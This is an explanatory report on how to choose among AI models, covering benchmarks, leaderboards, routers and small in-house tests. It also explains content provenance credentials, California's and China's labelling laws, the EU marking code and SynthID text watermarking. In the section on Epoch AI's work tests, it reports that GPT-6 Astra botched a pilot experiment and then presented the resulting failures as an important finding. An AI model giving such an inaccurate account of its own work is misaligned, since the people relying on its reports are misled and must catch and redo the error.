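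The Amsterdam team also asked 429 users of the city's internal chatbot what matters in a model. Quality and factual accuracy came first by a large margin. A panel of seven in-house experts had given its highest ratings to inclusion, which it took to mean that a model treats people the same whatever their gender, religion or origin. The chatbot users rated inclusion much lower, so one overall score could hardly have suited both groups. The user survey is by far the largest of the three samples, but it covers what people value and reveals little about how ordinary users choose.

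### What a single score hides

Many overall scores are weighted averages. If a model scores $s_k$ on task $k$, and the task has weight $w_k$, the overall score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k s_k,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on translation, while model B scores 68 and 74.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% coding, 30% translation | 74.0 | 69.8 |
| 30% coding, 70% translation | 66.0 | 72.2 |

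Model A is the better choice for anyone whose work is more than about 54% coding, and Model B is better for everyone else. A leaderboard's designer has to choose how much weight to give each kind of task, so readers whose work has a different mix may draw the wrong conclusion.

In Arena's overall ranking, the weight of each kind of task depends on how often users happen to ask about it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company looking for a model to clean up spreadsheets would have missed all three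 if it had tried only the overall top 20.

#### Language and type of task

Samson's team tested more than 30 models in Dutch and rated them from 1 to 5 in several areas. GEITje 7B Ultra, a small model built for Dutch, got the lowest rating for factual accuracy but was the only model to get a 5 for simplifying text. A city that wants to rewrite its letters in plain Dutch could reasonably shortlist the model, but should not let it answer questions about benefits. The simplification rating comes from an automatic comparison with existing simplified texts, so someone would still have to read the rewritten letters.

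An accuracy score also may not show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5 had the highest factual accuracy in the Dutch tests (0.76 out of 1). But on 530 prompts that a model could not or should not answer as asked, such as questions with a false premise, it acknowledged the problem only 14% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A civil servant checking a rule may find GPT-4o's caution more useful than a few extra correct answers.

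#### Settings and surrounding software

In the Amsterdam tests, the researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Differences in settings may also explain why the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA but averaged 55% over 16 runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI could not identify the exact cause, because testers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

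Comparing figures from different companies is risky, partly because the companies sometimes test against different rivals. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI compared Astra mostly with its own previous model. Artificial Analysis ran both new models through the same tests and put Fable 5.1 ahead on its two main indices, even though OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere.

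The software around the model also affects the score. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests models on office work with 47 tools, such as customer records and email inboxes. One entry is Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as a fallback, so its score covers both models. A customer who pastes text into a chat window has none of those tools and may get quite different results.

#### Cost, speed and reliability

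Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 65. But O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. It also took more than four minutes to begin an answer. Such delays could be acceptable for reviewing legal documents overnight, but not for a customer support chat.

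An average can also hide how reliable a model is. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test in which each model attempts every business task five times. A task counts as solved only if all five attempts succeed, and Fable 5 came first with 57.8%. If every task were equally hard, that result would mean a success rate of about 90% per attempt, since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59. If Fable 5 always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its success rate per attempt would be 57.8%. A business would find the second pattern easier to manage, because it could give people the tasks the model always fails and leave the rest to the model.

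### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI publishes a general index of model capability and tests models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models were roughly level at the top of the index in November. On the employees' tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades models on tasks that include designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the share it meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task.

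A model that scores 65% may have done less than two-thirds of the job. In one task from an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who received that report would have had to spot the mistake and repeat the experiment.

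GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% in that earlier round, published in October. The 17-point gap appeared three weeks later, with the next versions of both models. Anyone who chose between the two companies based on the October result would soon have had reason to reconsider.

Epoch AI's staff set tasks from their own work and judged the results by their own standards, so their ranking may not apply elsewhere. Another test of professional work put the same two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they found it weak at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate to focus on work where the strongest models are most valuable. Amsterdam's civil servants would learn little from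 either test about how well a model simplifies letters.

### The case for a general ranking

These differences matter less if models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A general ranking would then average out the quirks of individual tests and let most people pick a good enough model with almost no effort.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on scores rising together in this way. Epoch AI places all models on one scale of general capability and fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the scores on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability $C$ is

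$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise around that point. If success on one benchmark were unrelated to success on another, no single value of $C$ could predict a model's scores on both.

The index works well for broad comparisons but less well for choosing between the leaders. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These scores are close, which is consistent with the argument for a general ranking, but a programmer who chose the overall leader would get the model that scored lower on software engineering.

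#### How closely the rankings agree

Jung and colleagues measured how closely Arena's overall ranking agreed with separate rankings for 53 categories of prompt. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

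The three highest correlations with the overall ranking, all above 0.93, were for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. The lowest were 0.76 for simple questions, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Even 0.60 is substantial agreement, so the overall ranking contains useful information about every category.

An overall ranking is much less reliable for picking the best model for a particular task. In a ranking of 53 models, a correlation of 0.93 corresponds to a typical difference of about six places, and a correlation of 0.60 to about 14. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. These figures may overstate the agreement between different benchmarks, because all the votes came from one website, whose users may reward the same style of answer in every category.

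Correlations tend to be weaker among the best models, whose scores differ little to begin with. Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, compared scores on GDPval, a public test of professional tasks, with scores on its own extended version, which uses tasks it has not published. Its leaderboard gives these figures for five models:

| Model | Public test | Mercor's version |
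|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The model with the lowest public score came first on the unpublished tasks. The squared differences in rank add up to 24, so the rank correlation is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and Mercor has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. But a buyer choosing among a few leading models faces a similar comparison.

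A general ranking is a good way to exclude weak models, and it may be all that someone with varied, undemanding questions needs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the less powerful Opus 5.5. If so, most people lose little by choosing the less suitable of the two. A company that plans to send a million similar requests has much more to gain from comparing models closely.

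### Tools that help people choose

#### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Jung and colleagues built a leaderboard that lets users choose categories of Arena prompts and give some of them extra weight. The ranking changes as they do, and they can read examples of the prompts behind it. Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried it in 45-minute sessions. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular purpose, such as a customer service chatbot.

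The tool changed some participants' minds. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they needed. Several found that a broad category that seemed relevant contained many irrelevant prompts. However, the researchers did not check whether the chosen models did the job well, or compare the participants with people using an ordinary leaderboard.

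Narrow categories also contain few votes. Jung's team divided the prompts into 400 small groups, leaving each model with an average of about 13 battles per group. One participant sensibly ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because the sample was so small.

Samson and colleagues took a simpler approach for Amsterdam. Their public overview rates each model from 1 to 5 for accuracy and honesty, and shows bias, cost and, where known, energy use separately. That should help the staff who couldn't interpret raw scores. The city's experts reviewed the overview before publication, but the researchers did not test whether it leads to better choices. They recommend using it to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task.

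#### Rankings for a single prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method Jung and colleagues discuss, predicts a separate ranking of models for each prompt. It converts ratings into win probabilities as Arena does, but gives each model a different rating for each prompt. A buyer could average the predictions over a few hundred of their own prompts to rank the models for their mix of work, without running the ranked models on those prompts.

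However, predictions learned from votes can only be as good as the votes. Jung's team examined math questions from Arena that had a definite answer, using two language models to check the responses. When one of the two competing responses was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one only 74% of the time. A method that predicted these votes perfectly would sometimes recommend a model because people liked its wrong answers. The problem is probably smaller for tasks such as drafting a friendly email, where the reader's preference is most of what matters.

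#### Routers

A router spares the user the choice. One common design tries a cheap model first and sends the request to an expensive one only if the first answer fails a check. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per request and succeeds with probability $p$, and the expensive one costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c_1+(1-p)\,c_2$$

If the cheaper model costs $c_1$ = $0.10, the expensive one costs $c_2$ = $1.20, and the cheaper one succeeds 80% of the time, trying the cheaper model first costs $0.34 on average, compared with $1.20 for using the expensive model every time. This saves money whenever the cheaper model's success rate $p$ is greater than $c_1/c_2$, which in this example is only about 8%, but it takes longer when the first attempt fails.

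It can be hard to know when the cheap model has failed. Programmers can often run automatic tests, but there is no quick way to check whether a legal summary has left out an important clause. If bad answers pass the check, the router saves money by lowering quality.

The results that companies have released don't show how often a router picks the model that would have given the best answer. Cursor has reported cost savings, and Altman's figures for the GPT-5 router measure how many people used a reasoning model. Users can't easily judge the router's choices either, especially if the service doesn't disclose which model answered.

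#### Selection checklists

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) proposes a three-stage method for choosing a model, mainly for people who want to download one and train it further. The first stage excludes models that can't do the type of task, cost too much to run or have an unsuitable licence. The second covers matters such as language, specialist knowledge and whether the developer still maintains the model. Benchmark scores come only in the third stage, along with popularity and a trial on the user's own data.

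They report no test of the method, but the order makes sense. Reading a licence takes a few minutes and can save days of testing a model that the company isn't allowed to use.

Popularity is the least helpful item on the list. By Sayed and Schuldt's own figures, the most downloaded text-generation model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025 was GPT-2, with 11.6 million downloads in 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and hardly anyone would now choose it for serious writing. Sayed and Schuldt acknowledge that automated systems can inflate the count by downloading the same model repeatedly.

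### A small test on one's own work

A trial on real tasks avoids most of the problems with public scores, because the tester chooses the tasks, language, settings and standard of quality. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran such a trial for programmers who use Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. They tested 17 models on 21 tasks, with 63 runs per model.

| Model | Median minutes per run | Total cost | Successful runs (out of 63) |
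|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.4 | $75 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.7 | $120 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.8 | $146 | 57 |

A Rails programmer can see from this table, but not from a general index, that Fable 5.1 matched the accuracy of Opus 5 at a lower price and in less time.

Such tests can also show that a cheaper model is good enough. The media company Every (2026) is building a personal benchmark for each employee from the corrections they already make to AI drafts. Its head of evaluations, Mike Taylor, ran his own and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. Staff at Epoch AI found that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step. These are individual reports, and none compares people who ran their own tests with people who didn't. But testing is the only remedy discussed here for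 which someone checked the models' work on the job in question.

#### How to run the test

A useful test needs no special software:

1. The tester collects at least 40 recent tasks, with easy and hard ones in roughly the proportions in which they come up at work. The average will then have the right weights automatically.
2. Before looking at any answers, the tester writes down what an acceptable answer must contain. Past corrections are a good source.
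3. Each model gets the same tasks and instructions through the app or API that the tester will really use. The tester records the exact model name, settings, date, cost and time.
4. A colleague removes the models' names and shuffles the answers, and the tester marks each one as acceptable or not.
5. The tester counts the tasks on which only one of the two models succeeded.

Hong found that language models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model has to mark hundreds of answers, the tester should therefore mark a sample by hand and check that the two sets of marks agree. It also helps to keep the tasks private, so that developers can't train on them, and to save them for the next time a model changes.

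#### How many tasks separate two models

When a tester compares models A and B, tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't show which is better. Suppose that, out of 40 tasks, only A succeeds on nine and only B on one. If the models were equally good, each of those ten tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. Ten coin tosses split 9 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 2% of the time, so the tester has good evidence that A is better. A split of 8 to 2 would be much less convincing, because a split at least that uneven occurs about 11% of the time. With fewer than six such tasks, the result wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard even if the same model succeeded on all of them.

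The number of tasks to collect depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. If $g$ is the true difference between the models' success rates, and $q$ is the share of tasks on which only one of them succeeds, the number needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,q}{g^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% standard.

| True gap in success rate | Only one model succeeds on 20% of tasks | Only one model succeeds on 40% of tasks |
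|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 tasks | 80 tasks |
| 10 points | 160 tasks | 310 tasks |
| 5 points | 630 tasks | 1,260 tasks |

Forty tasks are therefore enough to reveal a large difference but will usually miss a gap of 10 points. The difference between 58 and 57 successes in the Rails test means almost nothing. Kryukov and Petrov would need about 3,000 tasks to confirm a gap that small, even if one model succeeded where the other failed on only 10% of them.

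New tasks are more useful than repeats of old ones. If each of $n$ tasks is run $r$ times, the uncertainty in a model's average has two parts:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{B+W/r}{n}}$$

$B$ is the variation between tasks, and $W$ is the variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, and $B$ and $W$ are both 0.08. Running 63 different tasks once gives a standard error of 5 points, while running 21 tasks three times gives about 7 points. Repeats are still worthwhile for a job where an occasional failure would be serious, since a single run can't show whether a model succeeds every time.

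When someone tests many models, the highest score is probably partly luck, as it is with private variants on Arena. Someone who tries ten models should test the best two again on fresh tasks. If the results still don't show which is better, the tester can reasonably choose the cheaper or faster one, unless a difference too small for the test to detect would still matter. A shop that uses a model to draft product descriptions can tolerate an undetected gap of five points, but a hospital that uses one to summarise patients' notes would need hundreds more cases before treating two models as equal.

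## Signed metadata in files and California's disclosure law

People who receive a model's output often had no part in choosing the model and can't query its endpoint. A picture in a consultant's report, for example, may pass through an editing program, an email and a website before a reader wonders what made it. Content Credentials are signed metadata meant to carry that information with the file. Their format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 members. Since August 2026, California has also required companies to put some of the same information into AI-generated images, video and audio.

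### How a Content Credential works

A credential has three parts, as C2PA (2025) explains. Assertions are statements about the file, such as that a program created it. A claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature seals the claim. An image generator makes a credential in five steps:

1. It writes the assertions. One compulsory assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and another binds the record to the file.
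2. For the binding, it computes a hash of the file.
3. It writes the claim, which refers to each assertion, and signs it with a private key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds the key. It can also add a time stamp from an independent service.
5. It stores the record in the file, or in a separate file if the format has no room for one, as with plain text.

To check the credential, a reader's software verifies the signature with the certificate and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If someone has altered the picture without adding a new record, the hashes differ and the check fails.

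A credential without a time stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, so the time stamp matters to a client who opens the file much later.

Credentials work better after editing than the signed receipts for text answers, which become useless if someone corrects a single comma. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new record that has its own hash and signature and refers to the earlier record, but edits made in other programs leave a gap in the history.

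### A record for a generated image

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives a sample record from an invented company, Fabrikam:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | `c2pa.created` | The tool made a new file |
| `when` | 2026-03-15, 14:30 UTC | Time of creation |
| `softwareAgent`, name | Fabrikam Text2Image | The tool |
| `softwareAgent`, version | 3.5 | The tool's version |
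| `digitalSourceType` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A trained model made the whole image |

The record for a new AI image must include at least the time, the tool and the source type. But the tool isn't necessarily a model. For example, Fabrikam Text2Image could be an app that sends requests to another company's model, or to several models.

Version 2.4 of the standard has a separate, optional AI disclosure assertion for details of the model. Companies that include it must give the model type, but can leave out the model's name and identifier.

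A company could fill in the compulsory field correctly without giving the reader any useful clue to the model's identity. The examples in Google's (2026) code for this assertion are ONNX, a file format, and Flax, a software library, both of which many unrelated models use. One of C2PA's own examples is "diffusion", a technique common to many image generators.

C2PA advises companies to fill in the optional fields when they have the information. Even when they do, the record may not identify a specific snapshot of the model. In the Fabrikam example, the model and the tool are both named "Fabrikam AI 2.0", and the model's identifier is a web address ending in that name. If Fabrikam updated the weights without changing the name, the records before and after the update would look the same.

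The standard also works for some documents. In another C2PA example, the record in a PDF shows that a writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. The consultant's writing app could mark the report in the same way, recording the app's name and version. But when someone copies text from a chatbot into an email, any such record is lost.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the statements and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA itself acknowledges. If a design app bought images from a cheap model and signed them as the work of an expensive one, the signature would still be valid and the hash would still match. An attested gateway that only passes on a provider's model name has the same weakness.

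C2PA tries to keep unreliable signers out. A company that wants its product on C2PA's public list of conforming products must sign a legal agreement and show that it meets the security requirements. These make forgery harder by protecting the signing key and the record, but they aren't an audit of which model the product runs.

An attacker can also bypass the signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how someone could remove a credential by taking a screenshot, then attach a false one and sign the file again. A cruder trick is to paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture that has no credential.

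*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) objects that the standard lets a credential exclude parts of the file from the hash, so changes to those parts go undetected. Some exclusion is unavoidable, since a record inside the file can't contain a hash of itself. But the paper argues that the check should detect changes to everything else, including other metadata. It also criticises promotional material for overstating what the technology can do.

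A missing credential is not evidence that a person made the file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a credential is evidence of provenance when present, but its absence shows nothing about where the file came from, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials.

### Whether credentials survive an upload

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and posted it on eight social platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the original file had a credential that mentioned Sora and named OpenAI as the issuer. All eight platforms removed the credential, although several of the companies involved belonged to C2PA. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to open. The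 test used only one video.

Some platforms read the metadata when a user uploads a file and add their own label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

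Those figures measure labels and don't show whether the metadata survived, because a platform can label a video correctly and still delete the record that named the tool. The platforms also weren't responsible for every failure. Meta, a member of C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its own AI site.

Credentials can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button preserved the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved a copy without it. In a separate test, Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata. The LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes a user's tests in which Sora videos had credentials only when downloaded without the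 visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos included them. These tests were small but involved ordinary steps that an honest user might take.

#### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. The image generator hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark. If a platform deletes the metadata, software can read the identifier and use it to find the record. If the picture has no watermark, the software can search for visually similar images, though C2PA recommends that a person check the result because the match may be only approximate. Both methods work only if the company stored the record.

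### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. A second bill, AB 853, delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. A third, SB 1000, changed the Act again with immediate effect on September 30, 2026.

The August version applied only to companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) removed that threshold, so the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, which could include a student with an image generator on a personal website. Systems that mainly help people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also ended an exemption for television, streaming and films, leaving only one for certain video games.

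#### The hidden disclosure

The Act's main requirement is a "latent disclosure", which people can't see but software can read. The original law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), listed four items:

- the name of the provider
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

SB 1000 kept these items but changed "version number" to "version information". It added a fifth item, whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes, such as cropping or sharpening, don't require a disclosure.

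The disclosure must follow widely recognised industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Content Credentials meet the first condition, but taking a screenshot removes them. A provider could come closer to meeting both conditions by combining a credential with a watermark. The watermark needs to hold only a short identifier, because the Act lets the disclosure link to a permanent web page containing the required information.

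The disclosure applies to images, video and audio, but not to text. If the consultant's report contains 20 pages of AI-written text and one AI-generated illustration, only the illustration needs a disclosure, and the client would not learn from it which model wrote the text.

Even for the illustration, the disclosure may not name the model. The Act requires the name and version of the "GenAI system", which it defines as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content. This could mean a model or a whole product. A company could plausibly argue that "Fabrikam Studio 3.1" is enough, even if the product uses a router to choose between several image models. The looser term "version information" makes this argument easier, since the Act doesn't define it.

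#### The free checking tool

Providers must offer a free public tool for checking whether an image, video or recording came from their system. People can upload a file or enter a web address, and the tool must show any information it finds about the system. SB 1000 renamed it from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because a tool that reads disclosures can't recognise an AI image whose disclosure is gone.

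Each provider has to cover only its own systems, so someone with a picture of unknown origin might need to try several tools. However, providers can share a tool by directing users to a third party's.

The original Act also required providers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 dropped this requirement. The bill's author argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, but hidden disclosures can create the same false impression if people treat "no disclosure found" as proof that a picture is real.

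#### Licensees and penalties

A company that licenses its system to another business must tell the licensee about its duties under the Act. If the company learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report what it did. If the company doesn't receive a satisfactory report, it must inform California's Attorney General. The company doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so it may not find out about such a change.

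The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is a small sum for a leading AI company but would ruin the student. Only the Attorney General and local government lawyers can sue. The Act gives private individuals no right to do so (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), so a customer who received an image from the wrong model would have to rely on other law.

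#### Duties that begin later

| Date | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect and display information about a file's origin, and not knowingly remove it |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the hidden disclosure |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Include a disclosure by default in what new devices record |

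The 2027 and 2028 dates come from AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). Another bill, AB 2713, revised the platforms' duties on the same day SB 1000 became law. Its final text, also from CalMatters (2026), requires platforms to show the name of the AI system that made or substantially altered the content. They don't have to show the system's version in the same place, but users must be able to inspect the rest of the information about it.

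The rule against removing metadata directly addresses the failure in the Washington Post's test, but it applies only to information in a widely adopted format and only where keeping it is technically feasible. A platform that compresses every video could argue that keeping the metadata is not feasible, though if it can read a credential during an upload, it can presumably also store a copy.

The duty on download sites may be harder to apply. The metadata comes from the software that runs an open image model, not from the model's weights, and anyone who downloads that software can delete the lines that write it. A site could comply by offering only packages that add a disclosure, but it can't control what happens on a user's computer.

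### China's labelling rules

China's labelling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video, as the EU's marking rules do. A provider must state in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated and include its own name or code and a reference number for the content. The required metadata does not include the model's name or version, so California's disclosure is more useful for identifying a system, though it applies to fewer kinds of content.

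China also requires visible labels in many cases, which California no longer does. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and warn users when they find it. If the metadata is missing but the user says the content is AI-generated, or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must add a more cautious label. The platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the file. The metadata can therefore identify the companies that generated and distributed a file without identifying the model.

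### Privacy

Credentials can record who created a file, and when and where, so a more detailed credential may reveal more about the creator. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones support these credentials. A record of time and place could help a newspaper authenticate a photograph of a protest, but it could also endanger the photographer.

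For AI-generated images, the main privacy concern is the prompt. C2PA's format can store the full prompt, any reference pictures and settings such as the random seed. This would help someone recreate the image, but a parent who asks for a birthday card might include a child's name and school in the prompt. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal data and advises companies to get the user's consent before storing them.

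In California, a provider's checking tool may not display personal information without the consent of the person concerned. The provider must also warn that person that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. Other software can still read whatever the file contains. The unique identifier also carries some risk because, although it needn't name the user, a provider that keeps records of its users' requests could match it to an account.

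Checking a file can also compromise the reader's privacy. If the credential is stored on a website, the site's owner may learn who is looking it up. C2PA acknowledges this risk and doesn't require software to fetch records stored elsewhere. When software recovers a lost credential from a watermark, it can read the watermark on the user's own computer and send the repository only the identifier, not the picture.

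## The EU marking code and Claude's text watermark

The European Union's AI Act covers text, which California's disclosure law doesn't. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. It doesn't require the mark to identify the model.

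The marking duty began on August 2, 2026 for systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). To comply, Anthropic changed how Claude randomly chooses between possible next words. The resulting watermark can help show that Claude was involved in producing a text, but it can't show which Claude model was involved.

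### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote, gives the technical details. It appeared on June 10, 2026, and signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signing is a recognised way to show compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof.

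The European Commission lists 266 organisations that had signed at least one of the Code's two sections by November 18. The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, although City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* called xAI the only major developer of language models not to sign.

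The Code uses "will" for measures that bind signatories, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

| Subject | Binding on signatories | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs | Signed metadata showing whether the content is AI-generated, plus a watermark | Recording the model identifier and version number in the metadata |
| Text outside a file, as in a chat | A watermark, if the text is longer than 200 tokens | Keeping a log of outputs |
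| Detection | A checking tool, free to nearly all users | Limiting checks of text watermarks to verified experts |
| Compatibility with other companies' tools | A common method by February 2, 2027 | Choice of method |

Text outside a file can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it. The 200-token limit is about 150 words. According to the Code, current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length.

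The Code encourages signatories to record the AI system's name, its provider's name and the time in a file's metadata, but says only that they "may" add the model identifier and version number. A company can therefore follow every binding rule without disclosing which model it used.

The February deadline may at least help readers identify the company. One method the Code allows is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detection tool to use. Someone with a text of unknown origin could then go straight to the right company's tool instead of trying them all.

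### How SynthID-Text chooses words

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini when Dathathri, See and colleagues published the details in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

A language model normally picks each token with a random draw. SynthID-Text replaces part of that randomness with numbers that look random but that anyone with a secret key can calculate again later. In the published design, it chooses each token in four steps:

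1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens of the text to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. Two rounds need four candidates, and three rounds need eight.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token.

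Anthropic uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%, and the seed produces these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 |

The software draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. In the second, "overcast" beats "windy", so the sentence continues with "overcast". If the four preceding tokens were different, the scores would change and "grey" might win. The method therefore doesn't favour a fixed list of words in Claude's text.

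Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Actually running a tournament of that size would require more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly. In their test on a small model, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57%.

To check a text, a detector recalculates the scores of the tokens that appear in it and averages them:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

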